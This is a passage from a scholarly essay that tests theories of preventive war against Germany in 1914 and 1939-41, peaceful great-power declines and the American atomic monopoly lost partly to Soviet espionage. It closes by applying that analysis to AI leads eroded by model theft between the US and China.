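A slow decline can also end peacefully. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. The losing state never fights, even early on, provided that each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, because the rising state always demands the most its opponent will give up without fighting. War becomes possible when one concession causes a jump in power, as the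 loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the jump has to be at least eleven percentage points.

The two results can be reconciled because the models make different assumptions about whether the rising state controls the shift in power. In the territorial model, the rising state sets the pace of its own rise and can keep it slow enough to avoid a war. In Krainin's model, the shift happens regardless of what either side decides, as it might when one economy grows faster than another.

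Economic growth does not always alarm the state that is falling behind. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew quickly compared with the American economy in the 1980s. Neither decided to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated them as threats to its security. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have changed the relationship between them at once. The article argues that dangerous shifts are usually ones a state chooses. That counts against a simple reading of Copeland, in which a rival's greater potential power is frightening in itself, though he could reply that Japan and West Germany were American allies with no need to arm against the United States.

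Levy also emphasizes sudden steps in a rival's power. A limited shift is most likely to provoke force when it would carry the rival over an important threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons. The step only has to make the rival much harder to coerce, even if it leaves the rival weaker than the declining state. Steps can also be non-nuclear. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway, once complete, would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia.

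### How long the loss lasts

Copeland's three forms of decline mix depth with duration. A power oscillation is short by definition, while stagnation and a weak economic base last a long time, so his scheme has no separate category for a severe but brief loss. Levy treats duration separately and expects states to use force more readily in response to a permanent shift than a temporary one. In his example, British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, which Levy regards as the critical reason they chose appeasement.

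A simple formula, which is only an illustration and does not come from Copeland or Levy, makes it possible to see how much duration matters beside the other considerations:

gain from attack = r × q × d × δ(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ)

In this formula, r is the chance that the attack works, q is the chance that the decline would otherwise happen, d is the decline's depth (the share of the yearly benefit that the state would lose), and L is its length in years. The last part adds up the years of loss, starting next year and giving less weight to later ones. With δ at 0.9, it equals 0.9 for a one-year loss and 9 for a permanent one.

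Suppose that an attack has a 0.8 chance of working, that decline has a 0.9 chance of happening, and that the state would lose 0.3 of the benefit each year if it declined. Suppose also that the state would lose 1 by fighting, a tenth of the total of 10, as in the first bargaining example. The state gains from attacking only when the result is greater than 1.

| Case | Gain from attack | Worth a war costing 1? |
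|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | 1.94 | Yes |
| Loss lasting seven years | 1.01 | Barely |
| Loss lasting one year | 0.19 | No |
| Permanent loss, but only 0.3 likely | 0.65 | No |
| Permanent loss, but only 0.1 deep | 0.65 | No |
| Permanent loss, but the attack has a 0.2 chance of working | 0.49 | No |

The terms are multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them can remove the case for war. A state certain of a deep and permanent decline gains nothing from an attack that cannot work, and even a well-planned attack gains little if the rival's advantage will disappear next year. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack stops being worthwhile if the probability of permanent decline falls to about 46 per cent, or if the loss from decline falls to about 15 per cent of the yearly benefit. The same calculation applies to a lead in AI, but the values are much harder to estimate.

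How long the attack's effect lasts also matters. The formula assumes that a successful attack removes the whole loss, but often it would only postpone it. If the rival can rebuild in three years, the attacker avoids at most three years of loss, and in the main example the gain falls from 1.94 to about 0.53. Levy makes the same point about strikes on weapons programmes, where the benefit may be too temporary to be worth the risk if the target can recover within a few years.

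The attacker's patience also matters. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, even the permanent loss is worth only 0.86, and the state stays at peace. Levy thinks that elected leaders may be less patient than others, because they would suffer the political damage of a war now but could leave the harm from delay to their successors. Experiments point partly the other way, suggesting that people discount future gains more than future losses, which would give a coming decline more weight than it has in the formula.

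The sum also treats the losses from war as fixed, although a failed attack on a strong rival would probably bring greater losses than a successful one. It includes only two states, whereas German generals in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but feared that by 1917 they could not beat Russia and France together. It leaves out alternatives to war, such as finding allies, rearming or getting a concession from the rival. An attack may be worth more than doing nothing but less than any of these.

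The sum also omits domestic politics and the kind of world that a war would leave behind. Levy cites Scott Silverstone's research on the Rhineland crisis of 1936, when German troops marched into territory that the peace settlement after the First World War had barred them from entering. Britain and France were still well placed to stop Germany by force. Silverstone argues that they held back partly because they feared that even a successful war would lack legitimacy with their own people and create an unstable order in Europe. Levy thinks this argument needs more evidence, but if it is right, Britain and France passed up a preventive war they could have won partly because they did not believe that winning would make them safe.

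## How the theory fares against past wars and peaceful declines

Copeland tests his theory on ten periods of history, from the war between Sparta and Athens to the Cold War. Nine of them ended in major wars, including those of Louis XIV and Napoleon and both world wars. The Cold War did not, so for that period he studies crises such as those over Berlin and Cuba. He argues that nearly all of the thirteen major wars or crises in the ten periods began because a strong state feared decline.

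Copeland admits one anomaly, the Seven Years War. In August 1756 Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony after learning that Austria and Russia were planning to attack him the next year. Frederick expected worse odds if he waited, which fits the preventive motive, though the danger was close enough that the attack could also be called preemptive. Under the theory, the attacker in a system with several great powers should be well ahead of the rest, but Prussia, with about four million people, was the smallest of them. The case suggests that a state that feels cornered may attack even when it is weaker than its rivals.

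### Germany in 1914

Copeland's best-documented case is Germany before the First World War. Germany had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land, and was industrializing. Copeland argues that German leaders chose a general war in the summer of 1914 because their army was then at its peak. He defended this reading in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's view that no government had wanted a general war before the crisis began.

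Part of Copeland's evidence is that Germany behaved differently in two similar crises. In the winter of 1912–13, during the First Balkan War, Austria and Russia both mobilised troops on their common border, and Germany held Austria back. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wrote to Vienna that forcing a solution would be a grave error while there was even a distant prospect of better conditions. The German army was still expanding, and engineers had not finished work on the Kiel Canal, which links the Baltic to the North Sea. By July 1914 Germany was ready, and Berlin urged Austria to act against Serbia, knowing that Russia would probably respond. On 6 July Bethmann told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war and that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". He also expected war to bring revolution whoever won, which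 is hard to reconcile with the older idea that German leaders wanted a war to calm unrest at home.

Copeland also points to Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August. German forces would not be fighting Russia for weeks, so the declaration had no military purpose. He thinks Berlin issued it to stop Austria and Russia from reaching a settlement. The same day, a report arrived that Britain might keep France neutral, and the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, complained, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well."

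Copeland sets out the disagreement with Trachtenberg as two rankings of what Germany wanted when the crisis began.

| Germany's preference | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland reconstructs it | Copeland's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Local war in the Balkans | Continental war with Austria's support |
| Second | Negotiated peace | Local war in the Balkans |
| Third | Peace on existing terms | Negotiated peace |
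| Fourth | Continental war with Austria's support | Peace on existing terms |
| Worst | Continental war without Austria | Continental war without Austria |

If Trachtenberg is right, German leaders risked general war to win something smaller, and would have accepted peace had they known what would follow. Copeland's account implies that no concession could have satisfied them.

The comparison with 1912–13 is the strongest part of Copeland's case, because the German government, its ally and its enemy were much the same in both crises. But German leaders feared Russia both times and were more prepared for war in 1914, so the comparison explains the war's timing better than it shows that fear of decline was enough to cause it. Moltke's outburst is weaker evidence. The Kaiser had just called for a halt to the deployment in the west, which Moltke thought would throw the whole army into disarray,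 and what Moltke wanted at that moment does not show what the chancellor had wanted in June.

In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why every great power on the continent, not only Germany, saw 1914 as a favourable time for war. Two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other, so a shift in power between them cannot explain why both preferred to fight that year. SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from Snyder's research institute, summarises his explanation as worries about allies combined with domestic politics in each country. Good Authority, a political science website, adds that the continental powers all planned to attack at once because they mistakenly thought attack was the best defence. Each would have done better to stay on the defensive, but this belief made preventive war look like a way out of their insecurity.

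Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace, at least until Russia finished its railways in 1917. They accepted war in late July only because they had concluded that Germany would start one anyway, and France wanted to fight it with Russia at its side. He reserves the word "preventive" for leaders who could have kept the peace and chose not to. The distinction is useful, but it complicates his own evidence. Moltke wrote to his Austrian counterpart in 1913 that a European war "must come sooner or later", and Copeland does not call the same reasoning preventive when French leaders use it. He could answer that Germany, unlike France, was in a position to bring about the war it predicted.

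Other scholars accept that Germany wanted the war but doubt that it was seeking safety. Lieber (2007) argues in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Lieber and Copeland both reject the view that Germany attacked because it feared its enemies would move first. They disagree about its actual motive, which is hard to infer from Germany's actions because dominating the continent would also have removed the Russian danger.

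The historian Stephen Schuker mostly sides with Copeland against Trachtenberg, but points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. He thinks it unreasonable to call a war preventive when the threat is ill-defined and its timing indefinite. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, finds the German fears not unreasonable. Copeland's argument requires only that German leaders believed in the danger. But if they inflated it without evidence, his account of rational leaders responding to a shift in power is incomplete.

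Levy treats German fear of Russia as one cause of the war among several, and puts more weight on circumstances that all the governments shared. In a study of the July crisis, Levy concluded that the structure of power and alliances, leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems had already made war likely by the time of the assassination at Sarajevo. Leaders had some room to manoeuvre, but it shrank as the crisis went on.

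### Rising against Britain, declining against Russia

Germany also serves as evidence for Organski's rival theory. *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, a master's thesis (Henripin 2007), builds a mathematical model of power shifts, applies it to Britain and Germany between 1871 and 1914, and concludes that the war fundamentally resulted from a German challenge to the British-led international order. A 2018 essay in The American Interest tries to reconcile the two accounts. It describes Germany as a rising power over the long run, but one whose leaders were deeply pessimistic when they made their decisions in 1914 because they feared the growth of the Russian army and new French conscription laws. On this view, the most dangerous state is one that has been rising and has promised its people greatness, but whose leaders come to fear they are losing the chance to achieve it.

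This solution is plausible for 1914, but it makes the theories harder to tell apart. If a rising state counts as a decliner once it peaks, most ambitious states will qualify at some point. A stricter test would be to identify which rival the decision-makers had in mind. Bethmann's private remarks to Riezler are about Russia, which supports Copeland.

Trachtenberg points to German behaviour that fits the theory less well. Germany had built a fleet that was bound to turn Britain against it, and in 1914 it adopted a war plan that almost guaranteed a fight with Russia, France and Britain together. The British prime minister had let Berlin know that Britain would stay out if Germany remained on the defensive in the west. "A child could see the problem," Trachtenberg writes. A government worried only about Russia had good reason to avoid both policies. They count against the idea that Berlin was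 calculating its security carefully, though they do not prove that Germany was out to replace Britain.

More documents may not end the dispute. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, from 1914-1918-online, describes a century of argument in which each consensus has proved "fragile and short-lived". In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez raise a further problem, that a case which helped scholars formulate a theory is a poor test of it. Organski and Copeland both had 1914 in mind when they wrote, so its fit with either theory is weaker evidence than a fit with a case they had not considered.

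### Germany in 1939 and 1941

Copeland explains the Second World War in much the same way. Germany was again the strongest military power in Europe, and its leaders again feared how strong the Soviet Union would become once it used its population and land to build up its industry. The timing of the war fits this explanation. According to Colonel Friedrich Hossbach's notes of a meeting in November 1937, Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its relative strength would decline after that. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Red Army was still recovering from Stalin's purge of its officers.

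The American Interest describes similar fears behind Germany's attack on Poland in 1939. Its economy was overheating. Germany had also rearmed early, and its military advantage would fade as the other European powers and the United States mobilised. Hitler told Mussolini in 1940 that it had become necessary "to begin immediately".

The same essay, however, calls it inconceivable that Hitler would never have started a major war. His programme required the conquest of Soviet land whether or not Soviet industry was growing. If so, fear of decline may explain when Germany attacked but not why. The essay's account of June 1941 also differs from Copeland's on which rivals mattered most. Drawing on the historian Timothy Snyder, it suggests that Hitler believed he had limited time to seize Soviet territory before British resistance and American entry into the war undermined Germany's position. A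 decision driven largely by concern about Britain and the United States supports Copeland's theory less well than one driven by Soviet industrial growth.

### Declines that ended in peace

Copeland chose his cases because a major war or a serious crisis occurred. Such a sample can show that attackers feared decline, but not how often fear of decline leads to an attack. Suppose eight major wars each followed a deep decline. If there have been sixteen such declines in history, half led to war, but if there have been 160, one in twenty did. Copeland's cases are compatible with either figure. His comparison of 1912–13 with 1914 helps because it includes a crisis that stayed peaceful, but both crises belong to the same German decline, which ended in war.

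The usual example of peaceful decline is Britain's relative to the United States. American output overtook British output in the 1870s and kept growing. Britain responded with concessions. In the 1890s it gave in to an American demand for arbitration of the border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a future canal across Central America, and in the following years it withdrew most of its warships from the western Atlantic.

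Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that Britain was not dominant in Copeland's sense, so he would not expect it to attack. It had a small army, an exposed colony in Canada and several other great powers to worry about. Britain had a better opportunity during the American Civil War, when the cabinet considered offering to mediate in 1862 and decided against it. But few ministers then can have foreseen how far the United States would rise.

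The British case is harder for the theory to explain if Britain is treated as the leading state. Around 1900 Britain was losing ground to both the United States and Germany. It accommodated the United States but built alliances against Germany, so decline alone cannot explain its different responses. Germany was closer, had a large army and was building a fleet within a day's sailing of the British coast.

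The theory has no such answer for the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Copeland argues that a state needs less strength to consider war when there are only two great powers, and the Soviet Union was one of two. Its economy was, by most estimates, no more than about half the size of the American one, its growth had nearly stopped, and its technology lagged badly. This looks like the entrenched stagnation that Copeland expects to lead to preventive war. Instead, Mikhail Gorbachev's government signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy a class of nuclear missiles, pulled its troops out of Afghanistan, and let its allied governments in Eastern Europe fall in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union itself dissolved.

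Nuclear weapons are the most obvious explanation for why the Soviet Union declined without starting a major war. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) describes the end of the Cold War as the most recent shift in power among the great powers and a relatively peaceful one, and predicts that nuclear deterrence will continue to discourage direct war between such states. In the bargaining model, too, states have reason to avoid a war that would destroy most of what is at stake. This is consistent with Copeland's theory, in which a declining state attacks only if it has a real chance of winning. But deterrence explains only why there was no war. Copeland also expects declining states to harden their policy or provoke crises, and the Soviet government did the opposite.

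Soviet leaders' belief in reform may explain their restraint. If they thought they could revive the economy by cutting military spending and opening up to Western trade, they did not see decline as inevitable, and a crisis would have ruined the reforms. This fits Copeland's later work. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes that work as holding that trade encourages peace only when states do not fear that their partners will cut them off. The explanation works well for 1987 but less well for 1991, when the reforms had plainly failed and the state was breaking up, yet Soviet leaders still did not attack.

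### Counting declines instead of wars

Finding out how often decline leads to war requires starting with cases of decline. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) does this for the great powers since 1870. It identifies eighteen cases in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by share of world economic output and did not regain it for at least five years. The usual response was retrenchment, in which a state cuts its commitments and military spending and leaves more of the work to allies.

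The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief by the same two scholars, reports that between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen states retrenched, depending on how strictly one defines the term. In one to four cases, or 6 to 22 per cent, war broke out near the point at which the state lost its place. Declining great powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years their military spending rose by 2.2 per cent, against 8.4 per cent for great powers that were not declining. In Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, Parent calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace".

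The brief also reports that six of the fifteen states that retrenched later regained their rank, and that none of the others did. This would matter a good deal for Copeland's theory, because a state that can recover by retrenching has less reason to fight. But the evidence is weak. Only three states did not retrench on the looser definition, and if each had the same 40 per cent chance of recovery as the rest, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of them recovered. States with better prospects may also have found it easier to retrench.

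MacDonald and Parent later expanded the work into a book, *Twilight of the Titans*, which covers sixteen cases. A Defense One review (2018) reports that most states, both large and medium-sized, responded with prompt and proportionate cuts. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) quotes the book as finding that only two of the sixteen kept their existing policies.

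These results are strong evidence against the idea that great powers in general respond to decline with aggression. They are weaker evidence against Copeland, who makes no claim about great powers in general. MacDonald and Parent's detailed case studies cover Britain in 1872 and 1908, Russia in 1888 and 1908, and France in 1893 and 1925. In most of these cases, the declining state was not the strongest military power in Europe. France arguably was in 1925, but it faced a disarmed Germany. Copeland would expect weaker states in a system with several great powers to be cautious, so their caution does not refute his theory.

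The way the study selects its cases also makes preventive wars harder to find. It starts from the moment a state loses its place, but a state fights a preventive war before that moment and, if it wins, may never lose its place. The list of declines would then omit that war. Krainin finds that a lasting shift in power may cause war only after a delay, so a search for wars near the transition would also miss one that came much later. Even without these problems, eighteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they are treated as a random sample, four wars would be consistent with a true rate between about 6 and 48 per cent.

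Statistical studies of many pairs of states avoid the problem of having few cases, but they lose the focus on dominant powers. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, defined the motive in terms of measurable changes in power and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Finding the motive in many wars is weak evidence that it causes war if it is just as common in peace.

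Levy thinks studies of this kind use the wrong measure of power. An index that combines military, economic and population figures into one number records gradual changes well, but it can miss the sudden changes that frighten governments. The completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme barely show in such an index. Levy would rather test several separate measures of power and add indicators for sudden jumps.

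Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found more support for the theory by using forecasts from a statistical model of states' future power to approximate what leaders expected. In each pair of states, as one state's forecast chance of winning a future war rose, the other became more likely to attack it. But the forecasts are still only a guess at what leaders believed, and attacks could become more likely while remaining very rare.

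*Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), an MIT thesis, gives Copeland some support against Organski. It uses more than 571,000 observations of nearly every pair of states between 1821 and 2001. When a shift in power led to war, the state that wanted to change the existing order did not usually start it. This is hard to reconcile with Jordan's later finding that rising states have usually begun the major wars of great-power transitions, although Jordan studied a much smaller set of wars. Fogg used the same sort of combined index that Levy criticises and still found an effect, so the index alone may not explain why Lemke found none.

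Fogg also found that faster shifts in power make war more likely, while MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a great power falls, the more it cuts back and the less it starts or escalates disputes. The two findings may be compatible. Fogg counted wars begun by either side, so a fast-falling state might behave more cautiously and still fight more wars because others attack it. Most of Fogg's pairs of states also include at least one that was not a great power. A declining state may be able to attack a weak but fast-rising neighbour without heavy losses, which it could not do against a great power.

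None of these studies can show how often the kind of state in Copeland's theory attacks. Monteiro and Debs note that the large, rapid economic shifts that might provoke preventive war are very rare. Since 1870, the clearest cases of a leading military power facing deep decline are Germany before each world war, the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and perhaps the United States as it lost its atomic monopoly in the late 1940s. The declining power attacked in two of these four cases, both of them German.

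## The American atomic monopoly, a lead lost partly to espionage

The United States in the late 1940s is the closest historical parallel to a state losing an AI lead through theft. It alone had the atomic bomb from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Soviet spies helped shorten this monopoly. Some Americans wanted to attack while the monopoly lasted or soon after it ended, but the government decided against it.

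### What the spies passed on

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British wartime team. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for members of the US Congress, reports that Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion in New York in 1944. This method separates the uranium that can fuel a bomb from the far more common kind that cannot. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and gave the Soviet Union detailed written data on both projects. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over uranium samples and a general report on atomic energy.

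The information let Soviet scientists avoid mistakes that the Americans had already made. The United States had built three plants to produce bomb-grade uranium, each using a different method. Gaseous diffusion, the method Fuchs knew, turned out to be far better than the other two. The committee's staff concluded that the spies together had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts believe Fuchs's material saved the Soviets one to two years.

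Nobody can check such estimates, because they depend on how fast the Soviet Union would have worked without spies. The committee's staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. They also accepted that the Soviet Union could have broken the monopoly unaided. If espionage saved the Soviet Union 18 months, it shortened the monopoly by roughly a quarter, from about 67 months to 49.

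Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb. Fuchs could tell Soviet scientists how to make one, but they still needed uranium, reactors and factories. Stalin began a crash programme on 20 August 1945. The first test came twenty months behind the Soviet government's schedule, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The country did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until late December.

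### A monopoly with very few bombs

The American arsenal was smallest when the monopoly was most secure. The Department of Energy published the official figures in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers but the same pattern.

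| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The officers who planned for war did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan that assumed a large supply of bombs when there were nine.

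A military study in May 1949 estimated that an American atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not break the population's will and might even strengthen it (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). That December the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved a war plan that took this into account. As Holloway describes it, the plan assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing. The allies would hold Britain and North Africa and eventually fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1942–45.

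The United States still had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union after its monopoly ended. It had 2,422 in 1955, according to Department of Energy figures, fourteen times as many as in 1949. But it was losing its safety from atomic attack, since even a much smaller Soviet arsenal could destroy American cities.

### The case for attacking first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. This simplifies Russell's position. He mostly urged the West to threaten war so that the Soviets would accept international control of atomic energy, and to fight only if they refused.

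Several senior officers were blunter in private. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who helped evaluate the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. The evaluation team recommended in its report that the United States rethink what counts as aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs bracketed and told the president that such a change was a political decision. Gentile treats all this as planning for preventive war, though some of it, such as a strike on bombers about to take off, would be preemption.

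General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, had made a clearly preventive argument, writing that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the country should be willing to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. Both men spoke a year after the Soviet test and during the Korean War, when the public already knew that the monopoly was lost.

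Marc Trachtenberg argues in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) that preventive thinking was common among American officials and officers until the mid-1950s. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, he thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars do. In his account, officials avoided risks in 1950 because the country was not ready for a general war, and became more willing to escalate in Korea once rearmament restored the American advantage. This gives Copeland some support, because he expects leaders who fear decline to harden their policy before they turn to war.

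President Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when planners thought mainly about how to win. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review completed in April 1950, is a better record of the government's reasoning. It compared four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war and a rapid build-up. It described American military capability as "declining relative to the USSR", so officials had a motive for preventive war. *NSC 68* nevertheless rejected war and recommended the build-up.

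### Why the United States held back

Copeland's explanation is that the United States had far more economic and potential power than its rival, so it could expect to reverse its decline by arming. Figures in the National Security Council paper support this, with American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet resources at about $65 billion. The Soviet Union was already spending 14 per cent of its resources on its armed forces, and the United States only 6 per cent. In an emergency each could devote about half its resources to defence, investment and aid, which would give the United States nearly $130 billion and the Soviet Union a little over $30 billion. According to the paper, a Soviet dollar bought considerably more fighting power, but the United States still had much more room to expand. Between 1950 and 1953 it tripled its defence budget. A leader without such an economic margin would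 have less reason to be patient.

NSC 68 also described serious military obstacles to a preventive war. It expected that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. The United States might survive such a war, but the allies it was trying to protect would suffer a long occupation.

NSC-68 also opposed preventive war on moral and political grounds. It warned that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" to the Americans responsible for it, and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. This would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. It did, however, call for American forces to strike first, if possible, when a Soviet attack was under way or imminent.

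All these reasons favoured the same decision, so the paper cannot show which mattered most. The small stockpile explains restraint well before 1949 but less well in 1953, when the United States had 1,169 weapons and President Eisenhower still did not attack. By then, though, the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs. Copeland's explanation covers the whole period, because the American economy stayed well ahead. But an explanation based only on power omits the moral objections, which the paper presents as weighty in their own right. Since Truman had already used the bomb against two cities, the moral limit that mattered was on starting a war rather than on using the weapon.

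### A strike on China's programme

A later case makes the explanations easier to separate. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme, an episode that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a precedent for preventive action against AI projects. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed little interest. American officials later studied options including sabotage and air strikes.

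In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack with high military risks or political costs. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The United States had 28,133 warheads in 1963, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, and China had none, so a shortage of bombs cannot explain American restraint. Ignorance cannot explain it either, since American officials had watched the Chinese programme for years. They did not know where all the important plants were, so a strike might have missed some. But Robert Johnson argued mainly that the loss would be small, because a small Chinese arsenal would worry the United States and its Asian allies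 without putting American superiority in doubt. This fits Copeland's theory, although a government that feared Chinese retaliation against its allies, or Soviet support for China, might also have held back.

### A theft the leader had not noticed

American leaders did not know how much they had lost to Soviet espionage until it was too late to prevent the loss. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, but investigators identified him from wartime Soviet telegrams only around the time of the Soviet test. He confessed in January 1950.

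The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. Analysts had little direct information, so they projected Soviet progress partly from American, British and Canadian experience. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb more than ten months before the earlier of the two dates.

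American leaders had always known that the monopoly would end, but they expected it to last longer than it did. Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, told the public that other nations' development of atomic weapons "was to be expected". In Krainin's model, the danger of preventive war is greatest just before a large drop in power, but a government that expects the drop in 1953 has little reason to act in the summer of 1949. Espionage brought the loss closer without making American leaders more afraid of it, because a leak that the leading state has not noticed creates no motive to attack, however much power it transfers.

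In late 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed May, and the British arrested May early the next year. American officials therefore knew more than two years before the CIA made its estimate that some atomic secrets had reached Moscow. To judge their position correctly, they also needed to know how much time the thefts had saved the Soviets.

Once a leader discovers a theft, it may instead overestimate how much its rival has learned. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had no proof that he had spied, but assumed in its study that Moscow now had everything he knew. That was prudent, since he could tell Soviet scientists in person. But a government that makes similar assumptions about every suspected leak could come to fear a decline that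 isn't happening.

The discovery of Fuchs's spying encouraged an arms race. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says the case definitely influenced a second one. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, Truman called for an all-out effort on 10 March. Neither order could restore the monopoly, and by then any attack on the Soviet Union would have been against a state with atomic bombs.

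### How close the parallel is to AI

The atomic case resembles an AI lead eroded by leaks in that a rival copied a technology the leader thought decisive, and theft sped up a loss that would probably have come anyway. But the United States lost a monopoly, while an AI leader is ahead only by degree of a rival that already has capable systems. The Soviet Union crossed Levy's nuclear threshold on a single day, and American instruments detected the explosion. No such event marks the fall of an AI lead from twelve months to nine, so a government may never decide that it must act now, and it may not recognise when it is too late to act.

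Soviet scientists also needed four years to turn Fuchs's information into a weapon, whereas a thief with suitable chips can run a stolen AI model almost at once. That leaves the leader little time to discover the theft and respond before the follower benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. A follower without enough chips would be more like the Soviet Union in 1945, with the knowledge but not the means to use it fully.

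The atomic secrets most important to the first Soviet bomb had left the United States by mid-1946. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy study reported no known successful atomic spying against the country after that, though Fuchs kept passing secrets from Britain. One transfer was enough because a bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949. By the time the United States learned about Fuchs, better security could no longer keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. By contrast, a follower that relies on stolen AI models has to keep stealing. Each new theft gives the leader another chance to notice, but also to stop the loss by improving its security.

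## Whether theft puts an AI leader in decline

A follower that keeps stealing models can keep the leader's advantage small, but that advantage may not be shrinking. Copeland's theory depends on whether leaders expect their decline to continue, and in 2026 the evidence on that changed within months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see). By late November the outlook had reversed. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

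### How far behind China is

Evaluators usually measure the lead in months by finding the earlier American model that a Chinese model matches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

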